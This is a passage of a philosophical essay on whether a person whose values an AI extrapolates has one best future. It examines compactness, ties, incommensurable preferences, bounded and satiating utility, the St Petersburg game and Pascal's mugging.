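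The two formulas do differ in how much Fred loses by stopping. If he drinks after a hundred years, he gives up less than 0.01 under the second formula, however much longer he might have waited, while there is no limit to what he gives up under the first.

The same can happen with whole lives. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, the philosopher Chris Tucker imagines a genie who will give you any degree of well-being you name. For every degree there is a higher one, so you have no best choice. Tucker calls these "Ever Better Situations", and philosophers disagree about whether any choice in them can be rational. A sufficiently powerful AI might put Fred in much the same position.

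In a 2015 reading group on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than humans, someone raised the worry that every future leaves a better one to strive for. This might mean only that people in a good future will always have something left to improve. A best future could still exist in that case. A life in which Fred gets steadily better at the violin, without end, is a single future that includes all his improvement, and it might be the best one. The worry is more serious if it means that for every complete future, including those with endless improvement, there is another that Fred prefers.

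The futures have to be complete. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock considers an office robot that has to deliver a document to one of two offices, where office 1 is the better choice. Going to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than just going to office 1, but going to office 1 and then recharging is better than both. One can nearly always add another useful errand, so Pollock concludes that partial plans have no optimum. Similarly, "Fred lives by the sea" cannot be Fred's best future, because he would rather live by the sea and also have good friends. Nothing can be added to a plan for the rest of the robot's existence, which Pollock calls a universal plan, or to a complete history of Fred's world.

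### Conditions that guarantee a best future

A best future exists if the feasible futures form a compact set and Fred's utility function is continuous on it. This is a standard theorem, usually credited to the mathematician Karl Weierstrass. "Continuous" means that small enough changes to a future make only small changes to its utility. A set is compact if every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that closes in on some member of the set. For futures described by a fixed, finite list of numbers, this means that the numbers stay within fixed limits and the set includes its own edges.

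The proof starts with a sequence of feasible futures whose utilities climb towards the highest level that feasible utilities approach. Because the set of feasible futures is compact, part of this sequence converges to a feasible future. Because utility is continuous, the utilities in that part converge to that future's utility. They also converge to the highest level, so the future's utility equals that level and no feasible future is better.

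Suppose Fred wants to reach a star ten light years away as soon as possible, and his ship can travel at any speed below the speed of light. Measured from Earth, the journey always takes more than ten years, and whatever speed he chooses, a slightly higher one would get him there sooner. No journey is best because the possible speeds, though limited, don't include their upper edge, the speed of light.

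In the wine example, we can add "never" to the list of drinking times, as the limit of longer and longer waits. The list is then compact, but utility is no longer continuous. Under the second formula, utility rises towards 1 as the wait grows, then drops at "never" to the value of an unopened bottle. A different measure of how close two drinking times are might make utility continuous again, but the list would then no longer be compact, because if both conditions held there would be a best time to drink, and there isn't one.

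The puzzle of Satan's apple, discussed in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004), has the same structure. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and lets Eve take as many as she likes. She can enjoy any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the garden. Each slice seems worth taking whatever she does about the others, yet taking them all is a disaster. The options already include the limit, but utility is not continuous at it. A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, describes such cases as sequences of choices that converge to a choice with much lower utility than the sequence suggested.

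The theorem still holds if continuity is weakened slightly, so that utility may jump up at the limit of a sequence but may not drop. A best future can also exist when the conditions fail. Ordinary wine has a best year to drink it, although the list of possible years is endless. Similarly, a person whose utility stops rising at some point (the next section calls this satiation) has a best future on an endless list.

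It may be easy to show that the set of real futures is compact if the AI has a finite region of space, a finite amount of energy and a finite time. Many physicists think that such a region can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, in which case the list of futures is finite for practical purposes and a best one exists. If time has no end, much depends on when two futures count as close. A natural rule is that they are close if they are the same for a long time from now. By this rule, futures in which something wonderful happens to Fred in year *n* get closer, as *n* grows, to a future in which it never happens. His utility can then be continuous only if he cares less and less about what happens in the very distant future. Some people do, but nothing in Yudkowsky's proposal ensures that Fred would still do so after extrapolation.

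Even if a best future exists, the AI might not be able to find it. Pollock makes this objection to universal plans. An agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties has to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. But having many situations to plan for does not always make the best plan hard to find, as another of his examples shows. A robot arm removes numbered blocks from a table when someone pushes the matching button. It always succeeds if the block is dry, and one time in ten if the block is greasy. There are 300 blocks and 300 chances to push a button, and each block removed earns 100 dollars. Treated as a formal planning problem, this has more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible states of knowledge. Yet everyone Pollock showed it to quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once.

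### Conditions that rule out a second one

There is also a standard condition under which at most one future can be best. It applies when futures can be mixed. A set of futures is convex if, for any two of its members, everything in between is also in the set. Fred's utility is strictly quasi-concave if any future strictly between two others has a higher utility than the worse of them, or than either if they are tied. In symbols, for any two different futures *x* and *y* and any *t* between 0 and 1,

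*u*(*tx* + (1 − *t*)*y*) > min(*u*(*x*), *u*(*y*)).

The proof then takes two lines:

Suppose *x* and *y* are different and both are best, with *u*(*x*) = *u*(*y*) = *M*.

The future halfway between them is feasible and has a utility above *M*, so *x* and *y* were not best after all.

In everyday terms, the condition describes someone who likes a balance. Suppose Fred has ten free hours a week to divide between music and friends, with *m* hours for music and *f* for friends. If his utility is √*m* + √*f*, each extra hour of either is worth less than the last. His only best choice is an even split, which gives him a utility of about 4.47. A split of four and six gives 4.45, and ten hours of one thing gives 3.16.

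If his utility is instead *m* + *f*, every split scores 10, so they are all best. If it is *m*² + *f*², because he only enjoys things he can do intensively, either extreme scores 100 and the even split scores 50, the lowest of any split. He then has two best weeks, one all music and one all friends.

Many of the most important parts of a life can't be mixed. Suppose that Fred could marry Anna or Beth. Nothing lies halfway between the two marriages. He could spend ten years married to each, but that is a third life, with a divorce, and he may like it less than either of the others. Having one child or another, or living before or after some great discovery, is similar. Convexity is a reasonable assumption for quantities that an AI could increase, such as land, the length of the day or the number of stars, but not for Fred's life as a whole.

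Allowing gambles would turn a tie between two best futures into a tie between infinitely many best options. The set of all gambles over a set of futures is convex, and a coin toss that leads to Anna on heads and to Beth on tails is in a sense halfway between the two marriages. But the utility of a gamble is only the average of the utilities of its outcomes, so if both marriages have utility *M*, any gamble between them also has utility *M*, whatever the odds. Strict quasi-concavity fails because it would require these gambles to be better than the marriages.

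### How likely exact ties are

Even without a theorem, ties for first place may seem too unlikely to worry about. If Fred's utilities for a million very different futures were each drawn independently from a continuous distribution, the probability that the top two were exactly equal would be zero. And if the life with Anna did tie with the life with Beth, a slightly better view from Anna's kitchen would break the tie.

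This argument only concerns ties for the best future, because ties among worse futures don't affect whether the best one is unique. Those ties are often unavoidable. With the utility √*m* + √*f*, for example, six hours of music and four of friends is exactly as good as the reverse. Whenever Fred can trade a little of one good thing for a little of another, he will be indifferent between many combinations.

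A bigger difficulty is that the utilities of different futures are not independent. Fred's utility depends only on some features of the world, such as his health, his friends and what he achieves, so any two futures alike in all these features must have exactly the same utility. Suppose he doesn't care whether a certain grain of sand on a lifeless planet lies an inch further to the left. Then for every future with the grain in one position, there is an equally good and otherwise identical future with it in the other. If there are a hundred independent details of this kind, each with two possibilities, each best future belongs to a group of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, best futures.

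An AI choosing between complete futures would find many that differ only in ways Fred doesn't care about. Small physical differences rarely stay small. On a planet with an atmosphere, moving a grain of sand will eventually change the weather, and perhaps someone will stay at home who would have met a friend. But a complete future includes all such consequences, and many arrangements of air molecules are compatible with the same weather, as far as anyone could notice, just as many patterns of weather are compatible with the same lives. It would be strange to insist that Fred must have even a tiny preference about each molecule. Extrapolation gives him more knowledge and more time to think, but neither gives him a reason to start caring about such differences.

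Symmetry can also produce exact ties. In the example with *m*² + *f*², Fred values music and friendship in the same way, so swapping them turns one of his two best weeks into the other. Real people seldom value two important things so evenly, and even a slight preference for music would leave only one best week. But a person may well be indifferent between a world and its mirror image, in which everything on the left is now on the right.

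### What counts as one future

*How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, an essay about an imagined mind whose only goal is to bring about utopia, takes the idea of equivalent futures much further. It begins with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. The paperclips could orbit each other, and their atoms could keep moving, without changing the machine's utility. The best outcome for the utopia-maximizer is likewise an enormous class of equivalent worlds rather than one exact world. According to the essay, the utopia-maximizer's utility would stay the same while people changed, formed new relationships and altered their societies, as long as nothing nightmarish happened.

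The claim is convincing about the atoms but less so about the relationships. Fred probably cares whether he makes peace with his brother. The essay is about a very abstract utility function that most of humanity might share, and an abstract description can leave out differences that matter to the people concerned.

The discussion under the essay contains a small model of this. A system can be in one of six detailed states, *a* to *f*. A coarser description has only two states: *x*, which covers *a*, *b* and *c*, and *y*, which covers *d*, *e* and *f*. One person prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and puts all three far above the rest. The coarse description makes *a*, *b* and *c* look equally good because it combines them into this person's best state, *x*, but on the detailed description only *a* is best.

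The model was meant to explain how this person could agree with someone whose favorite is *c*. They both want *x*, and *b* is the obvious compromise. A commenter replied that they still had to go back to the detailed states to find it, and had also objected that people care about actions in the real world, not abstract ones. That objection seems right for a single person. If *b* and *c* count as best only because they belong to *x*, then "best" means "good enough". The worlds in a class are equivalent for Fred only if he is indifferent between them when he knows the details.

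Whether Fred has one best future therefore depends on how finely we describe futures. If we describe them down to the atom, there are almost certainly many best futures, provided there are any. If we count futures as the same whenever Fred is indifferent between them, there is at most one, because all the best futures tie. This second result holds for anyone with a complete ranking, whatever they prefer.

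The useful level of description lies between these. It records everything Fred cares about and nothing else. A detail is idle if changing it alone never makes a future better or worse for him. The grain of sand is idle, but his wife's identity isn't, because he would like many lives less if someone else took her place. This is true even if his best life with Anna ties with his best life with Beth.

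At this level, the forum commenter's guess that a person has only one optimal future can mean that Fred's best futures differ only in idle details. That claim could be false. The argument that ties are improbable is also stronger here, because differences in sand and molecules no longer create ties. A tie would now have to be between two lives that differ in something he cares about, which would require either a symmetry in his values or a rare coincidence. Ties could also occur if further improvements stopped mattering to him beyond some point, which is why an upper bound on utility is important.

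### Futures that Fred cannot rank

The argument so far assumes that Fred can compare any two futures, but he may not be able to. When two futures are tied, any improvement to one makes him prefer it. When he can't rank them, he may still prefer neither after one improves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach vacation with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. Neither seems better to her. If someone offers her a seventh day at the beach, she prefers the longer vacation to the shorter one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the painting course.

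If the six-day vacation and the course had been exactly equally good, a seven-day vacation would have been better than the course, because it is better than a six-day one. But the seven-day vacation doesn't seem better than the course to Kay, so the original two options were not exactly equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they often call such options incommensurable. Some, following Ruth Chang, think the options can still be comparable in a looser way, as "on a par", but this wouldn't tell Kay which to choose.

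One can represent her preferences by scoring each option separately for family and for art instead of giving it a single number. For example, the short vacation might score (6, 0), the long one (7, 0) and the course (0, 8). If she prefers one option to another exactly when it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one, she prefers the long vacation to the short one but can't rank the course against either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends such representations because a single utility function can't represent what it calls "preferential gaps". Its example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. It also cites experiments as evidence that people have such gaps.

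A skeptic could say that Kay has a ranking but hasn't worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is still some controversy about whether incommensurable options are possible, but wide agreement that people often treat options that way. It also notes that comparing two very different things on one scale may just be too much work. Extrapolation should help if Kay can't decide because she is tired or doesn't know how much she would enjoy painting, since a Kay who knew more and thought faster could decide. But knowing more may not help if time with her children and learning an art matter to her in different ways, and her values don't determine how much of one is worth how much of the other. A better-informed Kay might only see the difficulty more clearly. The experiments tested ordinary people, so they don't show how many gaps would survive extrapolation.

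### The best and the merely unbeaten

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between best options, which are at least as good as every alternative, and maximal options, which no alternative beats. When a person can rank everything, the two are the same. When the ranking has gaps, an option can be maximal without being best. Of Kay's three options, the short vacation is not maximal, because the long one beats it. The long vacation and the course are both maximal, but neither is best, because neither is at least as good as the other.

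Sen applied this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two haystacks and starves because it can't choose. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, it has no best option, but it should still eat. Each haystack is maximal, and starving is not, because eating from either haystack is better. If Fred can't rank a life of hunting against a life of mathematics, an AI could likewise reject every future that is worse than another feasible one, then choose from those that are left.

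Like a complete ranking, a list with gaps always has at least one maximal future, meaning one that no other beats, if the list is finite and Fred's preferences never run in a circle. The AI can find one by starting at any future and moving to a better one until none is left. Without circles it never returns to a future it has left, so on a finite list it must eventually stop at a maximal future. An endless list can lack a maximal future, just as it can lack a best one. For example, Kay might choose from an endless series of ever-better wines and an endless series of ever-better cheeses, where she can't compare any wine with any cheese.

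Circular preferences are more damaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man attached to a device that runs an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets 10,000 dollars each time he moves up one, but he can never permanently go back. He prefers each setting to the one before it. At the top he would have ten million dollars and excruciating pain, and he prefers setting 0 to that. None of the 1,001 settings is maximal for him, because for each one there is another he prefers. A finite series of improvements is enough to produce a bad result here, whereas the wine puzzle needs an endless one. If extrapolation left circles like this in Fred's values, they would be an example of what Yudkowsky calls muddle.

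Gaps also affect uniqueness differently from ties. If two futures tie for best, the AI can toss a coin, and Fred has no reason to mind how it lands. The smallest bonus added to one of them would be enough to make him prefer it. If two futures are both maximal because he can't compare them, a small bonus doesn't settle the choice, and he may mind very much which one he gets. Either way, he loses something the other would have given him, and his values don't imply that he gets as much in return. No available future would have been better by his values, but the AI couldn't claim to have chosen the best one.

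### Whether rational preferences have no gaps

Gaps in a person's preferences matter less if they are a failure of rationality, since extrapolation might then remove them. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options. Without that assumption, the theory does not give a person a single utility function. Completeness is therefore convenient for the theory, but that doesn't give Kay a reason to have a preference she lacks.

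A better argument is based on what can happen when a person with gaps makes several choices in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable for Abraham. It is then permissible for him to set out. At the foot of the mountain he reconsiders and turns back, which also seems permissible, since saving Isaac is still neither better nor worse than obeying. But by now he has badly damaged his son's trust, so the outcome is clearly worse than if he had refused to set out, although each decision was defensible when he made it. Someone could exploit Kay in the same way, by getting her to swap the long vacation for the painting course and then the course for the short vacation. She would lose a day at the beach and gain nothing.

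Defenders of gaps can answer that Kay is not obliged to make these swaps. She can remember that she has already turned down seven days, and refuse to settle for six. Abraham can remember at the foot of the mountain that he could have saved Isaac with less loss, and keep going, or he can make up his mind before he sets out. This protects them from a sure loss, but it makes what each of them may do now depend on options no longer available. After swapping, Kay behaves as if she preferred the course to the short vacation. A critic might say that she has in effect filled the gap, though she could equally well have filled it the other way by keeping the vacation.

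Vulnerability to a series of bad trades also probably does not prove that a person's preferences are at fault. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes agents like Eve who can be led into a loss although their preferences show no obvious defect of rationality. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that such arguments have no force when there are infinitely many choices. Kay's case is finite, so their conclusion does not cover it directly, but it weakens the general step from "someone could exploit her" to "her preferences are irrational". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that step for finite cases too. They argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that designers could build AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent without fitting any single utility function.

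The argument from repeated choices has even less force for Fred, because it is about people who decide one step at a time. An AI that picks one complete future for him and carries it out never offers him a series of swaps. It still has to avoid changing course halfway for no good reason, as Abraham did, but it can do that by sticking to its plan, without ranking the alternatives it gave up. On balance, rationality doesn't seem to require Fred's extrapolated values to be complete, though they may turn out to be if all the gaps in his values come from ignorance or haste.

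If it did require completeness, he would still need a way to fill the gaps. Kay could fill hers by deciding how many days at the beach the painting course is worth. If she says five, the long vacation is best, and if she says ten, the course is. Either answer gives her a complete ranking and one best option. But if nothing in her values favors one number over the other, equally faithful extrapolations could produce either ranking, which is the problem Yudkowsky calls spread.

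## What an upper bound on utility does to the set of best futures

A LessWrong commenter guessed that any individual has only one optimal future, except when utility has an upper limit and the AI has vast resources. To test that exception, suppose extrapolation gives Fred one complete ranking of futures, and the AI can bring about any feasible future with certainty. We can ignore ties between futures that differ only in details Fred doesn't care about, such as the position of a grain of sand.

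### The same ranking with and without a bound

Suppose Fred cares only about how many good years he lives, and his utility is the number of years. This utility has no upper bound, but we can give it one by replacing each value with its arctangent, which increases with the number of years but never reaches π/2, or about 1.571. Ten years then have a utility of about 1.471, a hundred years 1.561 and a thousand years 1.570. A longer life still has a higher utility than a shorter one, so Fred ranks lives exactly as he did before.

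Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that if *f* is an increasing function, *f*(*u*) represents the same preferences as *u*, because *f*(*u*(*x*)) is at least as high as *f*(*u*(*y*)) exactly when *u*(*x*) is at least as high as *u*(*y*). Which futures are best depends only on how they are ranked, so *u* and arctan(*u*) always have the same best futures. Bounding Fred's utility in this way therefore cannot turn one best future into two, whatever resources the AI has. If the AI can give Fred at most a thousand years, a thousand is the only best number with or without the bound. If it can give him any number of years, there is no best number in either case.

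Taking the arctangent of Fred's utility would change which gambles he accepts, as *u*/(1 + *u*) did, but not how he ranks futures. An AI that can deliver any feasible future for certain needs only that ranking.

Changing the formula can sometimes remove a bound too. If Fred's utilities stay below some number *B* but come as close to it as you like, then 1/(*B* − *u*) rises whenever *u* rises and has no upper bound. For the wine that improves for ever, the formula *u*(*n*) = 1 − 1/*n* has a bound of 1, and 1/(1 − *u*(*n*)) is *n*, the other formula for the same wine. Both formulas describe a man who would always rather wait another year, though only the first is bounded.

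No rescaling can remove the bound if some possible future is at the top of Fred's ranking. If that future has utility *M*, then after any order-preserving rescaling *f*, no future will score higher than *f*(*M*). Under certainty, then, the AI learns very little from the fact that Fred's utility is bounded. It needs to know whether any possible future is at the top of his ranking, how many are, and whether it has the resources to bring one about.

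Some rankings have no utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a person who cares first about the amount of one good and uses a second good only to break ties. If both amounts can vary continuously, each amount of the first good would need its own interval of utility values, and the number line can't hold that many intervals without overlap. This person therefore has no utility function, and it makes no sense to ask whether her utility is bounded. Yet she never finds two different bundles equally good, so she can have at most one best bundle.

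### Plateaus, peaks and limits that nobody reaches

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong post in favor of bounded utility functions, treats being bounded as equivalent to having a maximum and a minimum. The wine example shows that this is a mistake, because 1 − 1/*n* has an upper bound but no maximum. The post's author tries to imagine better and better utopias and finds that the changes seem to be "asymptoting towards an optimum". If that means getting ever closer without arriving, then for every utopia there is a better one. The author contrasts this with someone whose utility is the number of paperclips in the universe and who can always improve a world by adding more. On that reading, the gains shrink for utopias but not for paperclips, and neither case has a best possible world.

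It is therefore worth separating three kinds of bounded utility.

If Fred's utility has a plateau, it rises until he has enough resources and then stays at its highest value however much more he gets. Economists call this satiation. Suppose he wants to own all the detective novels by ten dead authors. Once he has them all, more shelves make his life neither better nor worse.

Utility can also peak at a single point. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer who has an ideal bundle of goods and prefers whichever bundle is closer to it. Fred might feel like this about the temperature of his house or the number of guests at dinner. Here too, more resources eventually stop helping, because he would rather leave them unused than go past the ideal. But in this case only one combination ranks highest.

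Finally, utility can approach its bound without ever reaching it, as the arctangent of Fred's years does. Each extra year adds less utility than the one before but always adds some, so Fred never satiates and no possible future ranks highest for him.

In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises, a person likes the number 8 better than any other positive whole number, and otherwise prefers higher numbers to lower ones. Her utility could be 1 for 8 and 1 − 1/*n* for every other number *n*. If she can have any of these numbers, 8 is her only best choice. Without 8, she has no best choice, because there is always a higher number. Her utility is bounded in both cases, and neither gives her several best choices.

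### Dividing time between two goods

Suppose that Fred has *R* free hours a week, and spends *a* of them on music and *b* with friends. His total utility is *g*(*a*) + *g*(*b*), where

*g*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*/4)² for *x* up to 4, and *g*(*x*) = 1 for anything more.

The first hour of either activity adds about 0.44, the second 0.31, the third 0.19 and the fourth 0.06. Further hours add nothing, so each activity contributes at most 1 and no week can score more than 2.

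If he has six hours, the only best split is three and three, with a utility of 1.875. Moving half an hour from one activity to the other would lower this to about 1.844, because he would lose more on the activity he cut than he gained on the other. With eight hours, the only best split is four and four, which gives him the maximum utility of 2. With twelve hours, any split with at least four hours of each activity gives him a utility of 2, so four and eight, five and seven, and six and six are all equally good. Three and nine is slightly worse, because extra hours of one activity cannot make up for the missing hour of the other.

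Fred's utility function, including its upper bound of 2, was the same in all three cases. With six hours he couldn't reach the bound. With eight he could reach it in only one way, because he had no time to spare. With twelve he had four hours left over after getting enough of both, and he could divide them however he liked or leave some of them empty.

Now suppose that he never quite gets enough of either activity. Replace *g* with

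*h*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*x*/2),

where *e* is the constant 2.718… The value of *h* gets closer and closer to 1 as the hours increase, but never reaches it. His total utility still cannot exceed 2. With twelve hours, however, only six and six is best, with a utility of about 1.90. Five and seven gives him about 1.89, since the hour he takes away from one activity would have added about 0.032 there and adds only about 0.020 to the other.

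| Free hours | Best splits if Fred satiates (*g*) | Highest utility | Best split if he never satiates (*h*) | Highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 and 3 only | 1.875 | 3 and 3 only | about 1.55 |
| 8 | 4 and 4 only | 2 | 4 and 4 only | about 1.73 |
| 12 | every split with at least 4 of each | 2 | 6 and 6 only | about 1.90 |

Giving Fred more hours doesn't change this. If an AI gave him a hundred free hours a week, fifty and fifty would still be his only best split under *h*. Forty and sixty would be worse by about two billionths, which is too little to matter in practice but enough to prevent a tie. Under *h*, Fred's utility is strictly quasi-concave, so two splits can't tie for best. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a consumer with a fixed budget and a similar liking for balance has at most one best bundle. Under *g*, strict quasi-concavity fails once Fred has time to spare,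 because six and six is no better than four and eight or eight and four, even though it is the midpoint between them.

The commenter's guess was about optimal futures, and Fred has only one under *h*, but many other weeks come close to it. With twelve hours, every split with between about 3.4 and 8.6 hours of music gives him a utility of at least 1.8. So a bound that Fred only approaches can make many futures nearly as good as the best one without any of them matching it.

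### Several best futures without a bound

Fred can also have several best futures when his utility has no upper bound. When his utility was simply *m* + *f*, every split of his hours was best, although more hours would always have raised it. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer with the same preferences, and say these make sense if the two goods differ only in ways that don't matter to her. If one good costs more, she has a single best choice, which is to buy only the cheaper one.

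When Fred's utility is *m*² + *f*², his two best weeks, one all music and one all friends, are very different ways to live. Their tie is more than indifference to detail, which might be all there is to the consumer's ties, since she doesn't care which good she has. Fred's case also has no bound and no satiation, because more hours always allow him a higher utility.

An upper bound can even have the opposite effect to the one the commenter guessed, leaving someone with many best weeks when time is scarce and only one when it is plentiful. Suppose that Fred's ideal week has six hours of music and six with friends, and that each hour too many or too few of either lowers his utility by 1. This is Osborne and Rubinstein's ideal-bundle example, with distance measured as the sum of the differences. The highest possible utility is 0. If Fred has at least twelve free hours, only the ideal week reaches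 it, and he leaves any extra hours empty. If he has ten, he must give up two of the hours he wants, and he doesn't mind which. He could spend four hours on music and six with friends, five on each, or six on music and four with friends. These weeks all have a utility of −2, so they are all best.

This result depends on how he feels about falling short. If one large shortfall bothered him more than two small ones, he would prefer five and five to the other splits and have a single best week in both cases. The example still shows that a bound and plentiful resources together do not guarantee several best futures.

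### How complete satiation has to be

When Fred satiated at four hours of each activity, he could get enough of everything. A single exception is enough to make the best future unique again. Suppose he satiates on music, with utility *g*(*a*), but never quite on time with his friends, with utility *h*(*b*). With twelve hours, his only best week has about 3.93 hours of music and 8.07 with friends. He stops about four minutes before he satiates on music because those minutes are worth slightly more with friends. Osborne and Rubinstein mention a simpler consumer, who buys up to seven units of one good and spends whatever is left on another, so she always chooses exactly one bundle, however rich she becomes.

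An unsatiated wish has this effect only if spare resources can serve it. If Fred also wishes that the dinosaurs had never died out, and no AI can change the past, that wish doesn't help to choose between uses of his free time. But many wishes that might survive extrapolation compete for resources, such as the wish to live longer, to know more or to have more people share in what he enjoys. If he always wants a little more of any of these, an AI has a reason to use whatever is left over on that wish.

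In the example with *g*, the best weeks all give Fred enough music and enough company, and differ only in what he does with the surplus. One could say that he has a single best kind of week and doesn't care how he spends the remaining hours. A limit on his utility as a whole, rather than on each good separately, can create ties between more different lives. Suppose his utility is √*m* + √*f* until it reaches 4 and then goes no higher. With eight free hours, only the even split reaches 4. With ten, one hour of music and nine with friends gives him 1 + 3 = 4. The reverse split also reaches 4, as does every split in between. More music would raise his utility if his week were worse in other ways, but not once the total has reached 4. Fred's best lives could then include both that of a solitary musician and that of a sociable man who barely plays.

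Fred's utility ranks complete futures, so a future in which he is jaded ranks low if he dislikes being jaded. A future on the plateau could be one in which he looks forward to every concert for the rest of his life. Satiation only means that more resources would not have made that life better. A commenter under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a person close to his maximum utility would care less and less about every new thing and end in a torpor that the commenter calls "utility death". That torpor would be a reason to doubt that the person was close to his maximum. There is a stronger reason to doubt that Fred's life could reach a point where it could not be better if he wants the supply of resources itself to keep growing, because then he may never satiate.

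Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". In 86 per cent of the countries, most people thought they could have that life with ten million US dollars or less, and in some countries most thought a million or less would be enough. But a minority, between 8 and 39 per cent depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get. They tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

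These answers make it hard to assume that everybody always wants more, but they are weaker evidence that utility plateaus. Someone who says ten million dollars might regard an eleventh million as harmless or as a burden. For people who want all they can get, utility may be unbounded, or it may keep rising towards a bound by smaller and smaller amounts. The question was also about money, which cannot buy five hundred years of good health, so a person who has no use for an eleventh million might still have a great deal of use for a powerful AI. The answers also reflect what people want now, while CEV is based on what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which could be more or less.

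### The corrected guess

The commenter may have used "a theoretical upper limit" to mean a highest level of utility that an AI with sufficient resources could actually reach. This is the most charitable reading, and it rules out the cases where Fred only approaches the limit. Even so, a reachable limit doesn't guarantee more than one best future, because only one future may reach it, as with the ideal week of six hours of each. The guess that Fred must have exactly one best future without a limit is also wrong, since he may have one, several or none.

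A corrected claim would be that Fred has several best futures whenever the AI can satiate him completely in more than one way. This assumes that he has one complete ranking of futures and that the AI can bring about any feasible one with certainty. If he never satiates, an upper bound on his utility gives no reason to expect more than one best future. The ways of satiating him must differ in something he cares about, since otherwise almost anyone would have several best futures. Certainty matters because an AI that might fail would have a reason to choose whichever of these futures it was most likely to achieve.

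The commenter was right that large resources matter, but their effect changes once Fred satiates. As long as he can leave resources unused, any week that was possible with six hours is still possible with twelve. Before he satiates, if extra hours allow a better week, none of his old best weeks is still best. Three hours of each activity was best with six hours, but it isn't with eight. Once he has satiated, no week can be better than his current best weeks, so they all stay best, and other weeks may be equally good. In the example with *g*, the best splits of twelve hours include anywhere from four to eight hours of music, and with twenty hours the range is four to sixteen.

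If more of both goods always makes Fred better off, he never reaches that stage. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a consumer like this always spends her whole budget, because she could use any money left over to buy more of both goods. An AI serving such a Fred would have a use for every hour and every star it could get.

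## Reasons for and against an upper bound on a person's utility

A bound on Fred's utility matters little if the AI is certain to succeed. But a real AI might fail to cure a disease or misjudge how long a star will last, so it would be choosing among gambles for Fred. It would have to multiply his utilities by probabilities, and whether those utilities can grow without limit would then matter a great deal.

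### The St Petersburg game

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the puzzle in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The probability of exactly *n* tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite. Yet three in four players win four dollars or less, and few people would pay even a hundred dollars to play.

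One reply is that a prize's utility need not be proportional to its value in dollars. Suppose each doubling of the prize adds the same amount to Fred's utility, so that 2ⁿ dollars has a utility of *n*. The expected utility of the game is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + …, which comes to 2, so the game is worth four dollars to him. But if the host raises each prize from 2ⁿ dollars to 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars, its utility becomes 2ⁿ, and the sum diverges again. This works on anyone whose utility has no upper bound, because for every *n* there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. It fails if every prize has a utility of at most some number *B*, because the expected utility is then at most *B* too.

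Suppose the prizes are good years of life, and Fred's utility is the number of years he gets. He would give up a thousand years for certain, or any other finite number, to play once, although his chance of winning a thousand years or more is only 1 in 512. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe an odd consequence when Fred can play either of two separate St Petersburg games, A and B. However B turns out, he will have won a finite number of years and would gladly trade them for a turn at A. But he has no reason to prefer A beforehand, because the games have the same prizes and odds. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the problem is that people with such preferences cannot give the game any value that an outcome could have, rather than that utilities are infinite.

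The problem can remain even though no AI could give unlimited prizes, because the AI cannot be completely certain where the limit lies. Suppose the most it can give Fred is 2⁴⁰ years, or about 1.1 trillion, and it gives him that whenever the coin takes forty tosses or more. The game then has an expected value of only 41 years. But if the AI assigns even a tiny probability to a physics that allows vastly more, that possibility could dominate its calculations.

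### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a problem of this kind, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that if he promised two thousand times the money, even a one in a thousand chance that he is honest would make the deal worthwhile. Pascal answers that he would believe that promise even less. The mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches a thousand quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance of receiving them is one in a quadrillion, the offer's expected value is a thousand happy days.

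Some people reject Pascal's wager about God because it involves an infinite reward. They cannot reject the mugger's argument for that reason, since all his rewards are finite.

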